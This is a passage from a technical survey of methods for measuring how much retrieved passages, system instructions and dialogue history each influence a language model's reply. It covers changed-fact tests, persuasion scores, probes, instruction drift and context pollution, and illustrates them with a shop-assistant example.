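Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the changed-fact test to six small open models answering questions from five retrieved passages. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new number, and from memory if it repeated the old one. They discarded most answers that contained both numbers or neither.

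Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The proportion generally rose with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 1.2% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest proportion, so model family matters as well as size. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

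Removal scores were poor at identifying which claims came from memory. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a score correctly orders a randomly chosen claim from memory and one from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out reached 0.541 to 0.667 across the six models, and ContextCite reached 0.507 on the one model it was tested on. The best approach compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

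Even that approach mainly detected whether the model could answer without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it switched to the new number for 191 of these when the passages changed. A correct answer without passages therefore doesn't show that the model's answer won't depend on them when they are present.

The study also shows that a changed-fact test can mislead if the original fact remains in the prompt. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original date in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When they corrected this and excluded questions that contained the date, the proportion of claims attributed to memory fell by about half.

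Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the new date was further from the original. The proportion was 4.6% at a distance of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model's answer gave the altered number but also included the original and a comment that the source seemed wrong. An investigator should therefore choose a plausible replacement and read the answers instead of only searching them for the two numbers.

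When the model already knows a fact, changing it in the passage also creates a disagreement that the original prompt didn't contain. A switch from "30 days" to "14 days" shows that the model can follow the passage, but its original answer could have come from either the passage or its own knowledge. If the model keeps answering "30 days", it may still have used the original passage and rejected only the altered one.

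### When current models follow a contradicting passage

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. A single sentence before each question stated a wrong answer. In one version, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In a third version, using 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer:

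| Model | Document and question only | After answering in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five did so essentially every time. The instructions therefore partly determine a retrieved passage's share of influence on the response.

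Models were also less likely to follow the document on well-known subjects. When Claude had already answered in an earlier turn, it followed the document for 95% of the questions about the least popular subjects and 72% of those about the most popular. In the second column, the model was also told that the source disagreed, which may account for some of the drop from the first column.

The high figures in the first column don't always mean that a document overrode a correct answer from the model's memory, because the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. In *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), some small models almost never gave a book's true author when the prompt named a false one, but several of them couldn't name the author without the false statement either.

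Fouilhé and colleagues compared 31 open models and found that larger ones tended to rely more on memory. However, rewording the question alone could change how often a model gave the memorized answer by up to 95 percentage points. Replacing the one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to follow it. A test on one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats passages in general.

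Instructions don't always work as well as they did for Jeripity Venkata's questions. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified facts on which each model consistently gave the same answer. When they told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with passages that supported its answer, 33.7% with plausible passages that contradicted it, and 71.8% with implausible contradictions, such as a claim that a dance party had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. When they told it to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that supported its answer.

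### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Instead of counting changed answers, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure how the probabilities of all possible answers change. The persuasion score of a context c for a question q is:

persuasion of c = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

The sum runs over every possible answer a, and p(a | q) is the answer's average probability over the possible contexts. The score is zero if the context leaves the probabilities at this average. The susceptibility score of a question is the average persuasion score of its contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

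susceptibility of q = Σ p(c) × persuasion of c

Suppose the shop tests two equally likely passages, one with a 30-day limit and one with a 14-day limit. A model gives the answer in the passage a probability of 0.9 each time and the other answer 0.1, so both answers average 0.5. Each passage then has a persuasion score of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, and the model's susceptibility is also 0.37. A second model strongly favors 30 days, giving it a probability of 0.95 with the first passage and 0.85 with the second. Its susceptibility is only 0.01, which means neither passage makes much difference.

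Du and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on 122 kinds of question, such as the official language of a country. Half of the people, places and other subjects were real and half were invented. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, questions about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context than those about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds when open-ended, and for 61 when yes-or-no. This fits the idea that in-weight knowledge reduces the effect of a passage. To save computation, they used only the probabilities of the next token, which can fail to distinguish answers that begin with the same token. The scores also depend on which contexts the investigator samples.

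A persuasion score doesn't show which answer the context favored. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) address this in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* with a targeted persuasion score, which measures how far a context moves the model's answers toward a chosen target. In a changed-fact test, the target would be the altered answer, "14 days".

### Reading the source from the model's internal states

Changing facts and calculating persuasion scores both require extra runs with altered prompts. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, can estimate the source of an answer as the model writes it. An earlier probe, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), was trained on prompts that contradicted what the model had learned in training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer argue that using such prompts mixes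 up where an answer comes from with how the model resolves a conflict between the prompt and its learned knowledge.

They avoided disagreements by making only one source available at a time. They took a name from a Wikipedia passage and tested whether the model could supply it without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the answer had to come from memory. Otherwise they left the name in, and the answer had to come from the prompt. They collected about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

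The best probes for Mistral-7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 out of 1, a score that gives equal weight to both sources. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording alone partly predicted the source. Without further training, a simpler version of the probe was 92% to 99% accurate on two other sets of questions. It did less well, scoring 0.724, when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer.

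When the model had learned the answer in training and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. These cases have no independent labels, so this figure can't be checked directly. But it is consistent with Abbas and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passage for 191 of 220 facts it had learned in training (87%).

The probe is most useful for monitoring short factual answers from an open model. It needs access to the model's internal states, and each model needs its own probe. Brink and colleagues found that it works poorly on text that has no clear name or fact to examine. Investigators also still need removal or changed-fact tests to identify which passage supplied an answer, because the probe doesn't show this.

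### The cost of increasing the passage's share

Making a model rely more on a passage can make its replies worse in other ways. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* with T5-base, a small model they fine-tuned on conversations about Wikipedia topics. Its input was the dialogue history and a piece of evidence, and they deleted different proportions of the words from one or the other.

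Two other models scored the replies. One estimated whether the evidence supported the reply, and the other estimated how likely the reply was as the next turn of the conversation. Deleting words from the history made replies more faithful to the evidence but a worse fit with the conversation. Deleting words from the evidence had the opposite effect.

Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. A reply that copies the evidence is faithful to it, even if it doesn't answer the question. If the shop shortened its dialogue history, the returns policy might gain a larger share, but the assistant could also lose track of which purchase the customer was asking about.

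## Reading the share of the instructions

A retrieved passage supplies facts, so most of its influence falls on a few words, such as "30 days", whereas a rule about style makes many words slightly more probable. Other rules, such as "answer only from the passage", change how the model uses another segment, and some matter only in rare situations. The share of the instructions therefore doesn't show whether the model followed them, since it can be small when the model complies fully and large when the model breaks a rule.

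### Why a share doesn't measure compliance

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, distinguish rules, which specify how to respond, from evidence, which provides the facts to rely on. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the content of the rule or the evidence, and recorded the difference in the model's internal state. When they added this difference back while the model processed the altered prompt, the original behavior returned in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence, averaged over three models. The internal state therefore held usable information about the rule, but they also found that a model can represent a rule without following it. To be followed, the rule has to contribute enough at the tokens where different replies are still possible, and its contributions must not cancel out.

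A total score can hide what happens at those tokens. In the returns example, removing the instructions made each of 24 routine words about 14% less probable, and these small losses made up almost all of the instructions' score. If the assistant had written three formal sentences instead of two, the instructions could have scored just as highly for the formal wording, even though the reply broke the length limit. Conversely, a model that writes formally by default would give much the same reply without the instructions, so their score would be close to zero even though the reply complied.

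Prohibitions get low scores for another reason. They mainly affect words that don't appear in the reply. Suppose the shop tells its assistant never to name a competitor. At one point in a reply, the model would name one with a probability of 0.05 without the rule and 0.001 with it. The probability of writing something else rises from 0.95 to 0.999, so the rule scores only log(0.999 / 0.95) = 0.05 for the reply the customer sees. For the competitor's name, the score is log(0.001 / 0.05) = −3.9. To measure a prohibition, the investigator should score the forbidden words as well as the reply.

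A rule for a rare situation should have a share close to zero in most replies. For example, an instruction to give a crisis line number to anyone in distress shouldn't affect a reply about headphones. Its share in that reply doesn't show whether the model would follow it when a user is in distress.

### Instructions that change the use of other segments

An instruction can raise the probability of a fact that it doesn't contain. Suppose the model learned an outdated 14-day limit in training, the passage gives 30 days, and the shop adds "answer only from the passage". For the target "30 days", the instruction alone produces no gain in log-probability, the passage alone produces a gain of 1, and the two together produce a gain of 3:

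| Score | Instruction | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Segment alone | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 2 |

The instruction gets a third of the Shapley credit, all of it from its interaction with the passage. It is more useful to report that the passage's effect is 1 without the instruction and 3 with it. An engineer who saw only the score for each segment alone might delete the instruction as useless and lose two thirds of the gain.

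An instruction can also reduce another segment's influence. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, telling models to rely on their own knowledge made them much less likely to repeat a document's false claim. A low share for a passage may therefore mean that the model followed its instructions.

### A test with 12 paragraphs of instructions

With a long system prompt, the investigator also wants to know which of its many rules affected a reply. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a June 2026 study, approached this question using the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

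At each layer, this model represents a token as a list of 3,584 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild such lists by combining a few patterns, called features, from a large collection. The SAE here had 32,768 features, of which about 128 were active at a time. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as numerical calculations or an enthusiastic tone. Another language model labels each feature by describing the texts that activate it most. Ordinary SAEs process one token at a time, but this study first averaged the lists over a whole turn or paragraph, which favors features for topic and style over features for particular words.

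An attribution graph links these features to one another and to the model's output. Each link, or edge, has a weight that estimates how much one feature's activity changes another's. If feature A is active in a paragraph of N tokens, and feature B is active in a later part of the conversation, the weight is:

weight from A to B = (1/N) × Σ aₜ × gₜ

Here aₜ is the activity of A at token t, and gₜ is the estimated change in B's average activity if A became slightly more active at that token. Dividing by N makes the weight a per-token average, so the shares are closer to densities than to shares of total influence.

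For the test, the researchers used Claude to write a system prompt of 12 paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and eight queries that each targeted one paragraph. They calculated each paragraph's share of the influence from the whole system prompt, then repeated the calculation with a neutral query that asked the model to write a few sentences to the reader. The results for turn-averaged features were:

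| Query | Targeted instruction | Share, neutral query | Share, targeted query | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and creator | Name and creator | 20.2% | 22.0% | +1.8 |
| A user who feels hopeless | Give a crisis line number | 6.2% | 7.2% | +1.0 |
| 347 multiplied by 28 | Show each step | 6.2% | 7.0% | +0.8 |
| An upcoming election | Don't discuss politics | 8.5% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
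| The Olympics in August 2025 | State the knowledge cutoff | 5.1% | 5.6% | +0.5 |
| A pasta recipe | Decline cooking questions | 9.1% | 9.6% | +0.5 |
| A sonnet about the sea | Offer a haiku | 4.4% | 4.8% | +0.4 |
| Fish near coral reefs | Give detailed marine biology answers | 13.8% | 14.1% | +0.3 |

The researchers also built graphs with two other kinds of SAE. The targeted paragraph's share rose in every case, by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points over baselines of 4.3% to 22.7%.

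The raw shares would be misleading here, so an instruction's relevance is better judged by how much its share changes from a neutral query. If all 12 paragraphs had equal influence, each would get 8.3%. The crisis line paragraph got only 7.2% on the message it was meant for, while the marine biology paragraph got 14.1% on its own query. But the marine biology paragraph already had most of that share with the neutral query. Relative to their baselines, the crisis line share rose by 16% and the marine biology share by 2%.

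The increases are small, and the test used only one system prompt and one neutral query. If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would rise by chance once in 256 tests, so the pattern is probably real. However, the researchers reported changes only for the targeted paragraphs, so the shares of other paragraphs may have risen by more. They also didn't report whether the replies followed the instructions, for example by giving the crisis line number.

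A separate check on 300 conversations measured how slightly increasing one feature's activity affected another feature. The edge weights predicted the direction of the effect almost every time, but predicted its size less well as conversations grew from two turns to six.

### Measuring whether the model kept the rule

To find out whether an instruction works, the investigator can switch it on and off over many prompts and check the replies. Suppose the shop tests two instructions, one to cite the returns policy and one to write at most two sentences, and counts how often replies cite the policy:

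| Instructions in the prompt | Replies that cite the policy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Cite the policy | 90% |
| At most two sentences | 10% |
| Both | 60% |

Logistic regression summarizes such results. If p is the probability that a reply cites the policy, and x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the first and second instructions are present and 0 when they are absent, the formula is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

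The fitted values are b₀ = −1.39, b₁ = 3.58, b₂ = −0.81 and b₁₂ = −0.98. The interaction term, b₁₂, is negative, so the length limit weakens the effect of the instruction to cite. The instruction multiplies the odds of a citation by 36 without the limit, from 0.25 to 9, but by only 13.5 with it.

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, present this approach for any number of prompt components. Their framework includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the model followed a rule, but their experiment used a continuous score. They asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=". Before it they placed one of seven short texts or none, and any combination of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, for a total of 8,192 prompts. The score was the probability of "5" as the next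 token, divided by its probability when the prompt was only "3+2=".

A regression without interactions explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS. Its coefficients also correlated strongly with Shapley values, at 0.97 and above 0.99. The five wrong examples lowered the score in both models, but the instructions had much less predictable effects:

| Instruction | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
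|---|---|---|
| Pretend to be a math expert | +0.05 | −3.06 |
| Ignore what comes next | +0.07 | −2.93 |
| To add, add the numbers | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| To add, subtract the numbers | +0.13 | +0.07 |

In GPT-OSS, asking for expertise lowered the score about as much as telling the model to ignore the question. In both models, the false rule for addition raised the score slightly. So an instruction's effect can have little to do with its meaning. The score counted only the first token, so an instruction could lower it by leading the model to write something else before the answer. The large negative figures therefore don't necessarily mean that GPT-OSS got worse at arithmetic.

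Interactions between the examples also mattered. The score with the query alone is 1 by definition, but the simple regression estimated it at 1.6 for Mistral and 3.3 for GPT-OSS. Adding interactions raised the explained variation to about 85% for Mistral and 80% for GPT-OSS. Most of the interactions between pairs of wrong examples that Lauziere and colleagues kept in their final models were positive, so a second wrong example usually lowered the score less than it would have alone.

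An investigator needs about 430 replies with the instruction and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result when the instruction raises compliance from 90% to 95%. If a rule applies only in rare situations, every test prompt should trigger it. Suppose an assistant is told to give customers in distress a crisis line number, and only 2% of customers are in distress. An assistant that never gives the number still appears to comply in 98% of conversations.

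Outcome measurements can also guide revisions. *Learning from Prompt itself*, which scores each unit of a prompt by how much the errors increase without it, also tracks whether an edit breaks cases that the old prompt solved:

drift = previously solved cases that now fail / all previously solved cases

Suppose a revised instruction fixes ten failures but breaks six of 100 cases that worked before. The net gain is four cases, and the drift, the share of working cases that broke, is 6%. The method treats drift above 10% as a reason to stop. In tests with GPT-4o on questions about sports, choosing edits by analyzing the weak parts of the prompt reached 76.8% accuracy after four rounds, versus 70.2% after eight rounds of random choices. This suggests that the analysis helps find useful edits, although the comparison doesn't test whether each unit's score is accurate.

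### Instructions in long conversations

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly models stop following their instructions. They had pairs of chatbots with different system prompts talk to each other. At each round, they replaced the latest user message with a test question and checked the answer with code, for example to see whether it was in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds and began to adopt those of the other chatbot. GPT-3.5 also drifted.

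The researchers then tracked the attention on the system prompt in one attention head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. This attention stayed nearly constant within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They note that this shows only that attention and compliance fell together.

They also tested a way to increase attention to the system prompt. If a head gives the system prompt a proportion π of its attention, their method replaces π with π raised to a power k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, 4% becomes 20%. Stronger settings (lower values of k) improved compliance but lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test. This shows extra attention can help a model follow its instructions, but it doesn't prove that the loss of attention caused the drift.

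Later studies have found similar drift, though it did not always keep increasing. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell as conversations grew longer, across several model architectures. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift leveled off in both rewriting tasks and τ-bench, a set of realistic multi-turn tasks, and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

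The drop can be modest even in a small model. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French. Over eight turns, users asked in English for the next chapter of a story. The French share of the replies fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% later, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. These figures don't show how much the largest current models drift.

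The instructions' share of attention should be expected to fall as a conversation grows, partly because they make up less of the prompt. If a model attended equally to every token, the shop's 120 tokens of instructions would get 5.4% of the attention in a prompt of 2,220 tokens and 2.7% in one twice as long. Actual attention isn't uniform, and attention totals are an unreliable measure of influence in any case.

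A model can keep following an instruction because it is continuing the text it has already written, even as the instruction's own influence fades. In another experiment, Xiang had two small models continue prompts in different languages. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's language from the generated text with 81% and 84% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But when both prompts were followed by the same text, the difference they made to the model's internal state faded about as fast as the difference made by changing a single word. The models had therefore kept to the language mainly because their own earlier words were in it.

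The same process can happen within a single reply. Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026), in *Production and Perception in LLMs*, had Llama-3.1-8B write poems, then measured the probability of the same words after a prompt that asked the model to rate the poem instead. Changing the prompt affected the first words most. According to the fitted curve, the effect halved about every 84 tokens, although the poems were only 100 tokens long. In two of the four other models tested, the effect always stayed larger than that of rewording the request. Instructions can therefore score low at the end of a reply even if they determined its style at the start.

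More influence from the instructions isn't always better. When Xiang increased attention to the system prompt in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of long outputs written entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

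An instruction may also have no influence because it is no longer in the prompt. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* describes a system that retrieves relevant parts of a conversation and stores lasting instructions separately. Without the separate store, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. A search for text related to the latest question can easily miss a rule about style, so the investigator should check that the instruction is in the saved prompt before attributing the failure to the model.

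To separate compliance from influence, the shop can ask the same kinds of question early and late in a conversation, each time with and without the instructions. In the runs without them, the earlier replies stay in the history. The results might look like this:

| Rule | Turn | Kept with instructions | Kept without them | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write formally | 1 | 98% | 40% | 58 |
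| Write formally | 10 | 97% | 93% | 4 |
| Cite the policy | 1 | 95% | 20% | 75 |
| Cite the policy | 10 | 60% | 15% | 45 |

By turn 10, the instruction to write formally has little effect because the model can copy the style of its earlier replies, and customers still get formal answers. The instruction to cite the policy has a much larger effect, but the assistant fails to cite it in 40% of its replies. The shop should repeat the citation instruction or move it closer to the question, even though it is already the more influential one.

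## Reading the share of dialogue history and state

The dialogue history is usually the longest part of a chat prompt, and it mixes text from different sources. The shop's history contains the customer's messages, order records returned by the shop's software, and the assistant's earlier replies. A single score for the whole history is hard to act on because it doesn't separate these sources. If the customer's messages had the most influence on the reply, the assistant may have accepted a claim that nobody checked. If an order record did, the reply depends on the accuracy of the shop's data. If the assistant's earlier replies did, the information first came from somewhere else, and the assistant may be repeating an old mistake.

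An investigator can therefore divide the history's score by author. Suppose Owen values, which divide a group's score among its members, split the history's score of 12 into 2 for the customer's messages, 1 for the order records and 9 for the assistant's earlier replies. Most of the history's influence then comes from the assistant copying its own earlier style and statement of the 30-day rule. Scoring the three parts separately raises the number of combinations from 8 to 32, which is still practical.

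### Early measurements

Researchers first asked whether dialogue systems used the history at all. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) altered the history in ten ways, such as dropping or reordering utterances and shuffling words, and tested the effect using four sets of conversations. The systems common at the time were rarely sensitive to most of these changes. Measuring an earlier turn's influence on such a system by removing the turn would therefore usually give a low score, even if a person would need that turn to answer well.

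Later work found that a little dialogue history helped and that adding more helped less. *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) measured how often a system's output exactly matched the correct output. The match rate was 78.6% with one turn of history, 82.6% with two, 83.0% with three and 84.5% with four.

In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) trained GPT-2 to predict when one speaker in a conversation would finish and the other would begin. At points where a speaker did finish, they added up the model's attention to each of the last five turns. The current turn received about 70% of the attention, and the four before it shared the other 30%.

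Integrated gradients showed that the current turn mostly raised the probability of a change of speaker, while the earlier turns tended to lower it. Someone who looked only at attention would attribute 30% of the prediction to the earlier turns and miss that they often made it less likely. The earlier turns were still useful, because the model predicted changes of speaker more accurately when it had access to them. Ekstedt and Skantze suggest that earlier turns may help the model recognize when a grammatically complete phrase isn't the end of a turn, though they didn't test this. Because they studied predictions of when a turn ends, their results don't show how much a reply's content depends on the history.

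### How much history real conversations need

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent chat models, from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, on 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds each. The models answered each user message after the first, both with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the answers for quality and for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgments and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on topic.

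| History kept | Models with comparable quality | Models that stayed on topic comparably |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Latest exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The summaries and the latest exchange often gave results comparable to the full history with about one eighth of the context. The standard for "comparable" was generous, since it included cases where the reduced version did significantly worse, as long as the gap between the two confidence intervals was no more than 10 percentage points.

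A language model classified 36.4% of the user messages as self-contained, meaning they needed no history. Deleting the whole history did so much damage because the other messages depended on it. An average share over a whole conversation can be misleading for this reason. If the history scored 0 on the self-contained messages and 11 on the rest, the average would be 7, which is wrong for both groups. It is better to report self-contained messages and follow-up questions separately.

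Dialogue history can have a large share of the influence on a response without making it any better. Replacing earlier replies with summaries shortened the new responses by about 25%, partly because the models stopped repeating themselves. The log-probability of the original, longer response might have fallen sharply even where the new one was just as good.

Dialogue history sometimes makes the response worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the prompt, the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. Huang and colleagues call such errors context pollution. A model that checked 729 responses by GPT-5.2 found these errors in 14.3% of them.

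The earlier replies in the main experiment came from the saved conversations, so other models had usually written them, despite the study's title. A further test used the models' own earlier replies, and keeping only the user messages often worked about as well as keeping everything.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Removing a model's earlier replies changes both the prompt's content and its length. Li, Li and colleagues (September 2026) separated these effects in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They gave five models tasks such as writing code, querying a database or solving math problems, with the requirements spread over several turns. After each conversation, they replayed the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

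Over 2,973 conversations, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.041. The small average conceals large effects in both directions:

| Group | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| All conversations | +0.027 |
| Tasks that required calling functions | +0.223 |
| Coding tasks | −0.133 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 |

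On tasks scored pass or fail, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. An average effect near zero can therefore mean that earlier replies often mattered, but helped in some cases and hurt in others.

To test whether the shorter prompt explained the gain, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one. The interval for the difference ran from −0.039 to 0.035, so there is no sign that length caused the gain, though it might have had a modest effect. The content of the earlier replies is the more likely cause, although a long run of one repeated word is an unusual prompt.

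Huang and colleagues tried more varied filler. They took 96 responses that the checking model had flagged for context pollution, replaced the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages or code of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The checking model flagged none of the new responses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. The filler also wasn't neutral. One new response included an apology for the earlier replies, describing them as "unrelated garbage text". An investigator who scores the history against filler should therefore read some of the new responses before trusting the scores.

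Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time. They selected 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. After each replacement, the model rewrote all its later replies, so the test also measured the replacement's indirect effect through them. At least one replacement improved the final score in 63.7% of these conversations. In the average conversation, 31.5% of the replacements helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% did harm.

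The 63.7% figure doesn't apply to conversations in general. The researchers chose cases with room for improvement and tried about six replacements in each, so some gains could have occurred by chance. When they ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect each time. Replaying the conversations with nothing replaced would show how many improve anyway.

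The shop also can't assume that the most recent reply, or the one the model attended to most, caused the assistant's mistake. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the effect of replacing it. In Qwen3-14B, the only model whose internal states the researchers examined, attention to a reply didn't distinguish the helpful replacements from those that changed nothing.

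All these tests keep the user's messages fixed, although the user might have replied differently if the assistant had said something else. The scores therefore describe the influence of the assistant's earlier replies within one recorded conversation, not how the conversation would have gone without them.

### When the history has a negative score

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found signs that dialogue history can make correct statements less likely. Their benchmark, *KnowMT-Bench*, has 801 questions on medicine, finance and law. They placed each question at the end of a conversation in which the model had written the earlier answers. In this setting, 12 of 13 models scored lower for factual accuracy and completeness than when they answered the question alone.

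To see how two of the models used the history, the researchers combined attention with gradients. The score of a history token j is:

score of j = [1 / (L × H × T)] × Σ A × sign(G)

Here L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads per layer, and T is the number of answer tokens that state useful facts. A is the attention weight from one of those tokens to j, G is the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, and sign(G) is 1 if G is positive and −1 if it is negative. The sum covers every head and all T of these answer tokens.

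The average score per history token was −0.0025 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.0029 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the history acted like noise for the useful parts of the answer. The averages are weak evidence for this because the formula uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size. Suppose one weight is 0.3 with a gradient of 0.001, and another is 0.1 with a gradient of −5. The formula adds 0.3 and subtracts 0.1, which gives 0.2. With the full gradients, the total would be about −0.5, because the second weight has by far the larger effect. The averages also can't be converted into a share.

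Changing the content of the history shows its influence more clearly. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced Qwen2.5-7B's earlier answers with accurate ones that people had written from reliable sources. The model's final answers were then more accurate than in the original conversations or with no history. In another test, they took 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well and changed only the previous turn. Accuracy fell when that turn contained correct but unrelated information, fell further with unrelated errors, and was lowest with errors related to the question.

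History is not harmful in itself, so if it has a negative score for a correct statement, the investigator should look for an earlier error on the same subject before shortening the conversation.

### Why a single pass misses the source

Models often restate earlier information, which makes its source harder to find. Suppose an order record early in a conversation gives the purchase date, and the model works out that the customer has ten days left to return some headphones. When the customer later asks how long they have, the model can copy "ten days" from its own earlier reply. Its attention may go mainly to that reply, and removing the order record may change its answer little because the earlier reply is still in the prompt.

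A method that scores all the earlier turns in one pass will then credit the restatement, not the record. That correctly describes the last step but is little help to an auditor. If the assistant miscounted the days, the credited restatement contains the same mistake, and the auditor can find it only by checking the order record.

Leave-one-out has this problem whenever the later replies stay fixed. Li and colleagues regenerated those replies after each removal, which measures the source's whole effect. If the investigator removes the purchase date and lets the assistant continue from there, "ten days" should disappear from both replies. This takes more computation because the model has to generate new text.

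### Tracing a claim back through the conversation

*Tokengeist* instead traces the recorded conversation backward by applying an attribution method repeatedly:

1. Score every earlier sentence for its influence on the target, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep up to three of the highest-scoring turns.
3. Stop at a turn if the user or the operator wrote it.
4. If the turn is a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool.
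5. If the assistant wrote the turn, make that whole turn the new target and repeat, up to eight steps from the original target.

Afterward it removes weak links, keeping only those with at least 85% of the score of the strongest link from the same turn.

In an example from airline customer service, the assistant tells a customer in turn 28 that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass gives the highest score to turn 27, which confirms that the booking has been canceled and doesn't mention insurance. Repeated tracing leads to turn 24, where the assistant decided that the customer was eligible. It based that decision on the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and an insurance entry in a record from turn 9. The assistant had found that record through a series of lookups that began with the user ID in turn 3.

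The trace ends at turns 23 and 3 because the customer wrote them. The assistant used the user ID from turn 3 to find the record in turn 9. Turn 9 matters more for checking the claim, because only the record shows whether the customer was insured. An auditor should therefore read the tool results along the path as well as its endpoints.

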